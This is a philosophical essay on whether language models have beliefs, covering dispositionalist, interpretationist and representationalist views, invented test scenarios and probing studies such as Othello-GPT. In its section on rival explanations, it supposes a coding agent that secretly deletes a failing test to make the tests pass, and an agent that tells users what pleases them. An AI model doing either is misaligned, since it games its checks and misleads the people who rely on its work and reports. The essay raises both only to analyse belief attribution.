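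One agent's starting description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident of the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like, and worked their suggestions into its plans. For Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, the best candidate for an agent's believing that P is its having a sentence that says P in its memory stream, and the best candidate for its desiring P is its having the sentence "You desire that P" there. The program uses these sentences in forming the agent's plans, so an agent that has them also has the dispositions that Stalnaker and Marcus describe. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that every viable narrow theory attributes beliefs to such agents.

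This solves the problem about desires, because the agent's goals are written down and its behaviour promotes them. Calling a file a record of beliefs doesn't prove that it is one, but we can test the claim by changing the stored date of the party. If the file does record the agent's beliefs, the agent should start inviting people for the new date.

The memory stream can't hold everything the agent takes for granted, however. The agent may order food for a party even if the stream never contains a sentence stating that guests like to eat. If the agent does believe this about guests, the belief depends on the model's weights. Narrow theories are also very permissive. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on Stalnaker's or Marcus's theory, even a simple program trained by trial and error could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. Anyone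 who finds this implausible can require a richer set of dispositions, and Schwitzgebel's conditions for belief\* are a reasonable place to start.

### Running the test

The following example, with invented results, applies all this to a hospital's assistant. Grapefruit juice can dangerously raise the level of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, in a patient's blood. To find out whether the assistant believes this, a tester runs three rounds of twenty trials, with each trial in a new conversation.

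In the first round, she asks directly whether grapefruit juice affects simvastatin, and the assistant answers correctly 20 times out of 20. In the second, she words the question in 20 different ways. The correct answer is sometimes "yes" and sometimes "no", so a habit of agreeing with the user would produce errors. The assistant answers 19 of the 20 correctly.

In the third round, the claim is relevant but the user doesn't mention it. He says that he takes simvastatin, lists what is in his fridge, including grapefruit juice, and asks for a week of breakfasts. The assistant succeeds if it leaves out the juice or warns him about it, which it does only 6 times out of 20.

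Even the 6 successes might be luck, since many breakfasts don't include grapefruit juice. The tester can check by repeating the third round with pravastatin, a similar drug that grapefruit hardly affects. If the assistant still leaves out the juice about 6 times in 20, its earlier successes had nothing to do with simvastatin. If it always includes the juice, the 6 successes are genuine, but with so few trials the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 15% to 52% (a 95% confidence interval), compared with 76% to 99% for the paraphrases.

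Next she should look for the kind of excuse Schwitzgebel allows. Perhaps the user asked to use up his groceries, and the assistant gave this goal too much weight. Perhaps he called the drug Zocor, and the assistant failed to connect the brand name with simvastatin. (Schwitzgebel's Joe has the same trouble if his fridge is full of Budweiser and he doesn't know that Budweiser is a beer.) She can easily test both by rewriting the request.

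A third possibility is that the assistant has the information but doesn't use it without a cue. If adding "check this against my medicines" raises the score to 19, that is probably what happened. People do this too. Schwitzgebel says he would recognize the last names of many college acquaintances but can't recall them without a prompt. The failure still matters in a hospital, because patients won't know to give the cue.

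Suppose the score stays at 6 whatever she tries. The table shows what follows from different versions of dispositionalism, and what would have followed if the third round had gone perfectly.

| Version | 20, 19 and 6 out of 20 | 20, 19 and 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness to agree with the claim | Believes it | Believes it |
| Narrow: acting as if it were true | No clear belief | Believes it |
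| Belief\* | Only for some purposes | Yes, if also stable under pressure |
| Schwitzgebel's wide theory | In between at best | In between, unless it also has the right experiences |

Under the narrow theory, the first set of results doesn't clearly settle whether the assistant believes the juice is dangerous, because its answers conflict with its plans. Assuming it wants to keep users safe, its answers make sense if the juice is dangerous, but most of the breakfasts it plans make sense only if the juice is harmless. The tester could still attribute the belief to the assistant by deciding that it doesn't care about safety when it plans meals, but she would need independent evidence of that.

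On Schwitzgebel's approach, how we should describe such a mixture depends on our purpose. He discusses a child who has memorized that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure who the Pilgrims were. We might say that she believes they landed there in 1620 if we are predicting her score on a quiz about dates, but not otherwise. Similarly, someone using the assistant to answer a pharmacology quiz could say that it believes the claim about grapefruit, but someone using it to plan breakfasts should not.

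### How consistent current models are

In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren and colleagues (2025) wanted to distinguish language models' lies from honest mistakes, so they first had to establish what a model believed. They looked for answers that stayed consistent across related questions, and found that larger models passed these consistency checks more often.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, compared what models said with what they chose. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Every model answered 16 separate prompts for each case, of which one asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a rough rating of how likely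 the event was, and thirteen asked for a decision.

Twelve of the thirteen decisions came with explicit stakes, which is a neat way around Chisholm's objection, because the prompt states what the model should want. For example, a prompt might say that missing a case of kidney disease is r times as bad as a false alarm. If p is the probability of disease, a model that follows this instruction should order the test when pr is greater than 1 − p, which means when

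p > 1/(r + 1).

With r = 4, the model should test anyone whose probability of disease is above 20%. Other prompts presented the same choice as a bet or stated the 20% threshold directly.

Smolin and Wilder then checked whether a single number for each case, which they call z and interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to all 16 prompts. They assumed that the chance of a "yes" decision rises with z according to

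logit Pr(yes) = a + b · logit(z),

where logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x), and a and b are constants that they estimated from the model's answers. The constant b shows how sharply the model's decisions depend on its belief. Take a model with a threshold of 20%. If b is 3, it will say yes about 8% of the time when z is 0.1 and 83% of the time when z is 0.3. If b is 1, those figures are 31% and 63%, so its decisions are much noisier. In Smolin and Wilder's results, more capable models came closer to deciding by a sharp threshold.

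To test the predictions, they estimated z from a model's probability judgments and used z to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the results by concordance, the share of comparisons that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5, while the most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and weaker ones scored much lower than that. For the best models, the single numerical probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

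Weaker models also responded to how the prompt presented the choice, often needing a higher probability before saying yes to a bet than to an equivalent choice without betting. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder cite a 2025 study by Pal and colleagues as arguing that models' stated beliefs and actions don't match. Smolin and Wilder's own results suggest that the mismatch depends a good deal on how capable the model is.

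These results are good evidence that strong models' decisions fit the probabilities they state, though a model can be consistently wrong and still score well. They are weaker evidence about the third round of the grapefruit test, because the decision prompts were built around the uncertain event and didn't test whether a model could identify it as relevant without help. Smolin and Wilder also kept only cases where a model answered all 16 prompts in a usable format, which left 63% of the Werewolf cases for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

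They also examined how much a model's stated belief depends on its reasoning in a particular conversation. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Ten answers that follow the same reasoning are therefore much weaker evidence of a stable disposition than ten answers from separate conversations.

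## Testing whether beliefs explain the behaviour

The hospital's assistant could say that grapefruit juice is dangerous with simvastatin, but it put the juice in most of the breakfasts it planned. A dispositionalist can describe this mixed behaviour without explaining it. An interpretationist (or "interpretivist") looks for the beliefs and desires that best explain it. Perhaps the assistant believes the juice is dangerous but cares more about using up the groceries. Or perhaps it believes nothing about the juice and has only learned the answer to a common question.

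### Interpreting a stranger

In his 1973 essay "Radical Interpretation", the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined someone trying to understand a speaker, Kurt, without knowing his language. She notices that Kurt usually assents to "Es regnet" when it is raining near him, and guesses that the sentence means that it is raining. But it could mean that it is snowing, if Kurt keeps mistaking rain for snow. Whether he assents depends on both what the sentence means and what he believes, and she doesn't yet know either.

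Davidson's solution was the *principle of charity*. The interpreter should assume that Kurt is right about most things, judged by her own view of the facts, and choose the meanings that make him right. Davidson didn't intend this as politeness. He thought a person can be wrong about something only if she is right about a good deal else. If someone puts Burundi north of Rwanda but knows that Burundi is a country in Africa, we can tell which place she is wrong about. If she had nothing else right about it, we couldn't. (Davidson later also required a believer to interact with another speaker and a shared world.)

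Sometimes it is charitable to reinterpret a word. In another of Davidson's examples, two people watch a ketch sail past, and one calls it a "yawl". Both kinds of boat have two masts, but the rear one stands in a different place. If the speaker has good eyes and a clear view, he probably uses "yawl" to mean a ketch. Similarly, if a user and an assistant have agreed to swap "north" and "south" for a puzzle, the output "Burundi lies north of Rwanda" is no evidence of a false belief.

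In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis starts from all the physical facts about a man called Karl and asks what Karl believes, what he desires and what his sentences mean. The answer should make Karl's actions reasonable given his beliefs and desires. It should also attribute to him the beliefs he ought to hold on his evidence, even where that evidence is misleading. This version of the principle of charity suits language models well. A chatbot whose training data ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup had good evidence that France were still the champions, so an interpreter should expect it to make that mistake.

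### Why several assignments fit

Interpretationists treat beliefs and desires as what Goldstein and Levinstein call a "package deal", but different packages can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a coding agent always tests its programs before handing them over. It might assign a bug a probability of 0.2 and a loss of 100 units, and testing a loss of 10. Skipping the tests would then have an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so it runs them. It would do the same if it assigned a bug a probability of 0.02 and a loss of 1,000.

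We could try to tell these packages apart by offering the agent a bet that pays 50 units if there is a bug. The bet is worth 10 units to an agent that puts the chance of a bug at 0.2, and 1 unit to an agent that puts it at 0.02. However, someone who thinks the agent puts the chance at 0.02 can reply that it values every unit ten times as much when there is a bug, which also makes the bet worth 10 units.

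This trick always works. If p(s) is the probability of a situation s, and u(a, s) is the value of doing a in that situation, the expected value of a is

Σ p(s) · u(a, s).

If we replace each p(s) with some other probability q(s), and each u(a, s) with u(a, s) · p(s)/q(s), every term in the expected utility sum stays the same, as long as neither p(s) nor q(s) is zero. The agent then makes the same choices, so no record of them, however long, can show which package of beliefs and desires it has. We reject the second package because its desires are strange, since nothing about a bug makes a unit of value worth ten times more. Lewis's principle of charity excludes packages like this because it applies to desires as well as beliefs.

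Lewis thought that the right constraints would leave only one account of what a person believes. If two accounts met every known constraint perfectly, he would conclude that philosophers had missed a constraint. Davidson accepted that more than one account could fit, and compared some of the differences between them to measuring temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

### Dennett's patterns

Daniel Dennett turned interpretation into a method of prediction, which he called the *intentional stance*. You treat a system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do what serves those desires. For example, if only one move saves a chess computer's queen, you can often predict that move without knowing how its program works.

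In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett used compression to explain what makes descriptions in terms of belief more than a convenient story. A row of 1,000 dots might alternate between ten black and ten white, except for 20 dots of the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule takes a few bits, and listing the 20 exceptions takes about 200 more, because each position needs about 10. The pattern is real despite the exceptions because it allows a shorter description of the row.

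Dennett thought beliefs were patterns in behaviour, and that attributing a belief could be worthwhile even if the pattern had exceptions. He also accepted that two interpreters might find different patterns in the same person, each with its own exceptions, and that there might be no further fact about which of them had found the real beliefs.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, judge explanations by how accurate their predictions are, how wide a range of circumstances they cover, and how easily people can derive the predictions. An explanation that does well on the three combined can be better than a more accurate one that nobody could use. Atomic physics could in principle predict when a friend will want coffee, but it's much easier to use her beliefs and desires. It's also easy to say that an apple wants to fall, but we can't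 use that to predict when it will fall, because we have no independent way to find out when it wants to.

Accounts of belief can allow for exceptions, as Dennett's does. People's beliefs don't explain why they shiver or make slips of the tongue, and a model's beliefs needn't explain all its output either. Suppose someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, and the model makes up a job for Lu at Harvard. Attributing that false belief to the model may still help us predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers to further questions about Lu were wildly inconsistent, the attribution would stop being useful.

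### Beliefs about text or beliefs about the world

We could explain the behaviour of a system built on a text predictor with either of two obvious packages of beliefs and desires. The *text package* combines beliefs about which tokens are likely with a desire to output likely ones. The *world package* combines beliefs about the subject of the conversation with a desire to help the user. Lederman and Mahowald grant that training data, weights and word prediction correctly explain the model's behaviour in the case of Lu. They still prefer to say that the model believes Lu is a French historian, because this makes its behaviour much easier to predict.

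A coding agent gives us a better test. Suppose a library's program charges late fees a day too early, and someone asks the agent to fix it. Bugs like this usually come from a wrong comparison, such as "greater than or equal to" where the programmer meant "greater than". In this program the comparison is correct, but the server's clock is set to the wrong time zone, and the agent has read a log that shows this. If the agent believes the clock is causing the problem and wants the fees to be right, it should change the time zone. If it just wants to write what usually follows complaints like this, it should change the comparison.

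Say the text package gives the time-zone repair a probability of 0.3 and the world package gives it 0.8. In ten separate runs, the agent makes that repair eight times. The ratio of the probabilities of this result under the world package and the text package is

(0.8/0.3)⁸ × (0.2/0.7)² ≈ 209.

So the result would strongly favour the world package. (All these numbers are invented.)

A defender of the text package can reply that we got its predictions wrong. A competent programmer would have noticed the clock, so the most likely text given this log is a description of the time-zone repair. The two packages then make the same prediction, and the ten runs no longer support one over the other. But to work out what a competent programmer would write, we first have to work out what is wrong with the program. The text package now requires the same reasoning as the world package plus an extra step,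 so it is harder to use and no more accurate.

The text package would explain the agent's behaviour better if the agent's work depended on features that affect what people are likely to write but not what is wrong with the program. For example, we could add a comment saying that the file is a beginner's homework and got a bad mark. An agent that wants to produce likely text should then write worse code, while the comment shouldn't matter to an agent that wants to help. A base model may well write worse code after the comment, since its training rewarded it for continuing bad homework with more bad homework. The assistant or agent made from it may not, so we may need different packages to explain the two systems.

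There is a more serious rival explanation for the behaviour of an agent with further training. Developers often reward coding agents for passing tests, so perhaps the agent wants the tests to pass and doesn't care whether the library's fees are right. The table shows what behaviour to expect from each desire.

| Situation | Wants likely text | Wants to help | Wants the tests to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
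| The log points to an unusual cause | Makes the usual repair, unless the log makes another likelier | Repairs the clock | Makes any repair that passes |
| A comment calls the file bad homework | Writes worse code | Writes the same code | Writes the same code |
| It could secretly delete the failing test | Deletes it if programmers usually would | Leaves it, or reports that it is wrong | Deletes it if that is easier |

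An agent that secretly deletes a failing test probably doesn't want to help, but it still seems to have beliefs, because it had to find the test and recognise that deleting it would remove the failure. We can therefore have good evidence that an agent believes a certain file contains the failing test, even if we are unsure what the agent wants.

### Whether models act steadily enough

Goldstein and Levinstein see striking new evidence for beliefs, desires and intentions in coding agents, because these agents pursue a goal through many steps and often follow a written plan. They consider this evidence richer than the evidence from games, such as a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues of how older OpenAI models shared money. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes a split, and if the other rejects it, neither gets anything. GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers after it had played the second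 role. It might have learned what it is like to receive a bad offer, but the earlier round could also have added more talk of fairness to its context.

They give three reasons against this: users set goals for the agent, it has no lasting memory between sessions, and competing influences shape its behaviour. They also cite Millière's argument that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than real deliberation about what to do. For an interpretationist, shallow tendencies are a problem if no single set of desires explains the behaviour better than a list of the influences would.

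Some philosophers regard instability as potentially the most serious threat to the view that beliefs explain a model's behaviour. Small changes to a prompt can change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. They reply either that each session is a separate agent, or that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't believe everything it says.

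We can test these replies. Suppose a tester asks a coding agent, in 40 new sessions, whether two programs can safely use a certain function at the same time. They can't, unless the programmer adds a lock that makes one wait for the other. In half the sessions the user says he thinks it's safe, and in the other half he says he thinks it isn't. The agent agrees with him in 36 of the 40. In each session, he then asks it to write code that uses the function from two programs at once. There are several possible results:

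- **It nearly always adds a lock.** Its code relies on the function being unsafe even when it has told the user otherwise. This supports the idea that it says what pleases him.
- **It adds a lock only where it called the function unsafe.** This is what we would expect if each session were an agent with its own view.
- **It adds a lock about half the time, whatever it said.** Neither reply explains this, and the tester has no reason to attribute a belief about the function to the agent.

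The tester needs two controls. She should repeat the test with a function that is plainly safe, in case the agent adds locks out of habit. She should also run sessions in which the user gives no opinion, because an agent might leave out the lock to please a user who thinks he doesn't need one. If pleasing the user explains the differences, they should mostly disappear in these sessions, whereas separate agents could still disagree.

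If an answer changes because of a comma or the order of two sentences, it's hard to see how the change could please anyone. A defender could say that users who write commas prefer different answers, but a preference made up to fit the result wouldn't explain it. Dividing a session into more agents whenever it contradicts itself has the same problem. Both replies can explain real data, but only if their defenders say in advance what the agent is supposed to want or where one agent ends and the next begins.

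### New names for new things

Lederman and Mahowald give another argument for attributing beliefs and intentions to models, based on the models' ability to invent names. They direct it against *bibliotechnism*, their term for the view that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written but has no beliefs of its own.

"Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?" first defends bibliotechnism against the easy objection that models write new sentences. A photocopied page about Shakespeare is about Shakespeare because an author wrote the original, even if the page blew into the copier by accident. On this view, a model's new sentences can get their meaning in a similar way, because the words come from human text and the model reliably combines them as people do.

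A model's use of a name is harder to explain when the model invented the name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts under the new name. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", a revolutionary who became involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody in the training data had used it for him. Lederman and Mahowald think the problem is even clearer if a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and names its parts, because those parts didn't exist before.

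On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to use it for something. If the model has intentions, it's easy to explain how it can introduce a name. If it doesn't, the intention has to come from a person, and Lederman and Mahowald consider whose it could be. People who rate a model's responses can't be essential, since a base model could probably do the task too. They also doubt that the user's intentions are needed, because the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random program had happened to produce the prompt.

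The developers might supply the intention that gives a model's text meaning, as the maker of a thermometer does for readings that nobody has thought of. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* takes this approach. Lederman and Mahowald object that one team could build a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another could build the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's text meant anything.

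The argument is only as strong as our confidence that "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that it doesn't, and claim only that new names provide some evidence for beliefs, desires and intentions. A tester can get better evidence from how the model later uses a new name. If a model calls one part of its picture "Bolo", and later gives correct instructions for moving Bolo without mentioning where it is, we can explain the instructions, without relying on any theory of names, by saying that the model believes Bolo is in a certain place.

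### Real beliefs, quasi-beliefs and make-believe

If the world package explains a coding agent's behaviour better than any alternative we can think of, Goldstein and Harvey Lederman would conclude that the agent really has the beliefs in it. They call their view *objective interpretationism*, and compare beliefs to tectonic plates. Plates exist if the best theory of geology includes them, and it includes them if they help explain the geological evidence. In the same way, beliefs exist if the best theory of behaviour includes them, whether or not the system has matching parts inside. But geologists also look for other evidence of plates, such as their edges and movements, so a critic can ask why we should ignore what is inside a system when we can examine it.

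Chalmers leaves open whether language models have beliefs. On his definition, a system has a *quasi-belief* if we can interpret its behaviour as believing something, and the interpretation makes sense of that behaviour and helps predict more of it. Interpretationists define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only to introduce a new term. He thinks current models are consistent enough to have many quasi-beliefs, even if they are too inconsistent to have any on some subjects. In the abstract for a lecture in May 2026, he calls the models "at least quasi-agents", which allows that they may be more.

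The term "quasi-belief" is useful when two programmers want to know whether an agent thinks it is writing for Linux or Windows, since they can answer without settling what belief is. But it is easy to misuse the term by implying that a model with a quasi-belief lacks a real one. People have quasi-beliefs too, because their behaviour fits the definition.

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that talk about what chatbots say is a kind of make-believe. He thinks their outputs are literally meaningless on most theories of meaning, because no intentions or conventions lie behind them. But we treat the outputs as meaningful, much as children treat a doll as a baby. In his view, make-believe explains a story about ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that imitated a therapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. Joseph Weizenbaum invented ELIZA, and his secretary asked him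 to leave the room while she talked to it. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory compares her to someone who cries at a play, and points out that if she had thought ELIZA was a person, she might have worried about switching it off at night.

Mallory argues that we can learn facts through make-believe. We treat a pocket calculator as answering our questions, and we trust it because the numbers it displays are reliably correct. If we extend this to belief, "the agent believes that the test server is down" would be true only within the make-believe. The make-believe would still be useful, because the agent's workings make it avoid the server whether or not anyone is pretending. An interpretationist will reply that this reliable pattern is what she meant by a belief, so a fictionalist needs to say what else belief requires. Mallory limited his account to the chatbots of the time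 and allowed that later systems might have intentions, so he might judge coding agents that make and follow plans differently.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reject the pretence and don't rely on interpretationism. They begin by observing that if you ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers correctly. They argue that anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it, and that anything that knows something believes it. Since answering is an action, and actions involve intentions and goals, they conclude that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours. They criticise the reply that it is "just autocomplete" by pointing out that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed cotton and linen and still valuable. They also warn against treating bad performance as proof that there is no mind, since young children make things up and nobody doubts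 that they have minds.

Those warnings are fair, but much depends on what "answers" means. In an ordinary sense of the word, a calculator reliably answers questions about sums, and few people think it believes that 17 + 25 = 42. If it doesn't really answer them, we need to know how real answering differs, and we may not be able to tell just by looking. An interpretationist can say that treating the calculator as a believer lets us predict nothing that we couldn't predict from the rules of arithmetic. Cappelen and Dever can likewise point to the huge variety of things ChatGPT does, but then the variety is the evidence for belief, and the single answer about Paris shows very little.

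### Whether interpretation attributes too much

DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretationism attributes mental states too freely, and calculators are one example. It's easy to tell a coherent story in which a robot vacuum wants to clean the flat, or the chess computer Deep Blue knows how to play chess, but the story may not match what happens inside the machine. He thinks quasi-beliefs are no better, because they keep the vocabulary of psychology but remove its content.

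Lederman and Mahowald require an attribution of beliefs and desires to do better than its rivals by their three standards, not just to be coherent. If a vacuum turns whenever it bumps into something, that rule predicts its route at least as well as a desire for clean floors does. Deep Blue is different, because few people could use its program to predict its moves, while anyone who plays chess can predict some of them by assuming that it wants to win. Many interpretationists would accept that Deep Blue has a few simple beliefs about the board. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject interpretationism, or to demand a richer pattern of behaviour.

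DeVita prefers to describe AI systems without psychological words. He replaces belief with the *B-state*, which a system is in when it responds to a query by drawing on stored information and producing an output with a level of certainty from 0 to 1. This avoids suggesting that the system has a human mind. But a B-state begins with a query, and one of the main uses of belief is to predict what a system will do when nobody has asked about the subject. For example, a B-state does not seem enough to explain why an agent that reads about a broken clock repairs it.

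### Block's machine

"Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that would converse sensibly but, Block argued, have no intelligence. Its programmers list every possible conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are sensible, and they store the list in the machine. When a user types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next reply. It could discuss Burundi as well as a geography teacher could, but only by looking up replies. If it has no beliefs, then behaving exactly like a believer isn't enough for belief.

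Nobody could build this machine. Suppose the user's side of a conversation runs to 1,000 tokens, with only two options for each. The machine would need a reply for each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) possible conversations, but the observable universe contains only roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Dennett and others have replied that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about something so far from possible, and that any real system that behaved as well would have to process information in a more interesting way. Block had anticipated this. He was objecting to a claim about what intelligence is, and a counterexample to such a claim doesn't have to be practical.

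Lederman and Mahowald discuss a much simpler case, ELIZA. They say that even if it fooled someone for an hour, it still wouldn't have beliefs, because treating it as a lookup table would be more accurate and would predict its mistakes. This argument doesn't show that Block's machine lacks beliefs, since that machine makes no mistakes during the hour. Nobody could use its table to predict anything, whereas attributing beliefs to it would predict its behaviour very well. It therefore seems to have beliefs by their three standards.

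An interpretationist can accept that the lookup machine has beliefs, and say that it only seems mindless because we are thinking about one lookup at a time. Or she can say that the beliefs belong to the programmers, who had to decide in advance what a sensible person would reply to everything. Their beliefs explain the machine's replies in the way that a Dungeons and Dragons player's beliefs explain what her character does. She can also require that a system produce its behaviour in a suitably economical way, but then whether it has beliefs no longer depends only on its behaviour.

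Today's language models aren't Block machines, which look up a stored reply to every possible conversation. Even a trillion weights are far too few to store all those replies, and nobody decided in advance what a model should say about a particular library's late fees. But a tester asks only a limited number of questions, and a model could have memorised the answers to a hundred. The tester can make this less likely by inventing new cases, such as a newly written program with an unusual fault. A tester who thinks Block's machine would have no beliefs even if it passed every test of this kind has to look at how the system produces its answers.

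## Looking for beliefs inside the network

Block's machine could discuss Burundi for an hour, but it contains only a list of conversations. No single part of it both represents the fact that Burundi lies south of Rwanda and helps produce every reply that depends on that fact. A representationalist can therefore say that the machine has no beliefs, however sensible its replies are. To find out whether a language model is different, she has to look at its activations.

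### Fodor's inner symbols

Jerry Fodor, the best-known representationalist, argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in inner symbols, which combine much as words do in a sentence. Someone who can think that Burundi lies south of Rwanda can also think that Rwanda lies south of Burundi, because the second thought only rearranges the same symbols. Whether she believes the claim or hopes it is true depends on the role the symbols play.

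Goldstein and Levinstein take two requirements for belief from Fodor. An inner state must affect what the system does, and its effects must make sense as reasoning. A state that represented Burundi's position but affected only a model's punctuation would fail the second requirement. Belief may not require inner sentences, though, which matters because neural networks have no obvious ones. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, also counts states that work like maps, such as a mouse's representation of places, because a map can be right or wrong too.

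In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein give a practical reason to look inside. To find out which of two claims a person thinks is likelier, we can let her choose between a dollar if one is true and a dollar if the other is. A language model can't receive the dollar and may not want it. On the other hand, researchers can record all of a model's activations, change one of them, and run the same text again from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought in 2024 that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal much. Coding agents have since weakened that part of the argument, but not the part about access. (A hospital that rents its assistant from another company usually has no such access.)

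### How a probe works

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train separately from the network. To build one for truth, they run a few thousand true and false sentences through the network and record its activations at one layer, usually for the last token of each sentence. The probe receives only these numbers and a label, "true" or "false", and never sees the sentences. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results along with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

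p(true) = 1/(1 + e^−(w·a + b)).

Here a is the list of activations and w is the list of the probe's weights. With two activations of 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0, the total is 2.5 and the probability is 0.92. Training adjusts the probe's weights to lower its loss on the labels and does not change the network's own weights.

Researchers then have to test the probe on new sentences, because a linear probe on a layer with 512 activations can fit almost any labelling of 513 sentences, even a random one.

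A probe's high score on new sentences shows that the activations carry the information, but the network may not use it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe two ways this could happen. The probe may compute the answer itself from something else in the activations, or it may detect information that the network carries but never uses.

Researchers can use *intervention* to test whether a network uses a representation that a probe detects. They edit the activations so that the probe's output changes, let the network finish its computation, and see whether its predictions change to match. For example, after "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers edit its representation of "these" from plural to singular and "apple" becomes more likely, the model was probably using that representation.

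### Othello from lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins, Bau and colleagues (2022) used both methods on a small network that had learned the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another of the player's own. Li and colleagues chose Othello because its rules are simpler than those of chess, but it still has far too many possible games for a network to memorise.

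The network, Othello-GPT, was trained only on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without the rules or any description of the board. It had eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move (the other four start with discs on them). In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied a version trained on games of random legal moves, so there was no strategy to learn.

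If Black opens a game of Othello with F5, the white disc on E5 is trapped between black discs on D5 and F5, so it turns black. White can now play D6, F4 or F6. Since White's move is random, the best possible prediction gives each of these a probability of 1/3, for a loss of 1.10 nats. To make that prediction, a network has to take account of E5's new colour, or do something equivalent, even though the list of moves contains only "F5".

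Othello-GPT learned to give legal moves high probabilities. Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, or about one per board.

Perhaps the probes had learned the rules and worked out the board from a record of the moves. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations to change the colour of a disc, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, even where those moves were illegal on the real one. Suppose we make such an edit after "F5", turning E5 white again. F6 is no longer legal, because it doesn't trap anything, but C5, E3 and G5 now are. A network that ignored this state and worked from the list of moves would still predict D6, F4 and F6. (No real game can produce the edited board, and Othello-GPT coped with impossible boards too.)

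Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation. Every game of Othello begins with one of four moves, so they trained a network only on games that began with three of them. It did equally well on games that began with the fourth. That rules out simple recall of games, though the training games had already exposed the network to the same squares and rules.

Their most accurate probes were not linear, so the probes may have computed part of the board state themselves instead of just reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes worked if they classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. A legal move has to trap the opponent's discs whatever their colour, so the network can use the same computation for both players. Researchers who had tried only linear probes for black and white could have wrongly concluded that the network had no good representation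 of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried new probing methods on several other language models, and some of the main results held up.

### Local rules and tangled maps

Goldstein and Levinstein cite a 2024 analysis by Lin and colleagues, who suggested that Othello-GPT computes the legal moves from the board through thousands of narrow rules. One might be "if D4 is mine, E4 is yours and F4 is empty, then F4 is legal", with separate rules for other squares. A person who knows Othello applies one rule to the whole board.

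This reading accepts that the network represents the board, and concerns how the network uses that representation. Goldstein and Levinstein think that if the reading is right, the network's behaviour may be less psychological, since a believer is supposed to apply a few general principles to many beliefs. But people also rely on many learned patterns, so the number of rules doesn't seem decisive. A bigger limitation is that Othello-GPT's internal state for square E4 can affect only which moves it predicts, whereas the geography teacher can use her belief about Burundi to plan a drive, correct a pupil or win a bet.

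Larger models show more of this flexibility. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answered questions that required combining separately stored facts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated a representation of Texas on the way to "Austin". When the researchers replaced this with a representation of California, the answer became "Sacramento". This looks much like drawing a conclusion from two beliefs.

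Vafa, Chen, Rambachan and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, got a much less encouraging result. They trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. The networks became good at planning routes, but their outputs often broke two rules: routes that end at the same corner should allow the same next turns, and routes that end at different corners should eventually allow different ones. Vafa and colleagues also used the outputs to reconstruct the street map each network seemed to be following, and the results looked little like Manhattan. The networks' route planning also broke down when they had to take detours.

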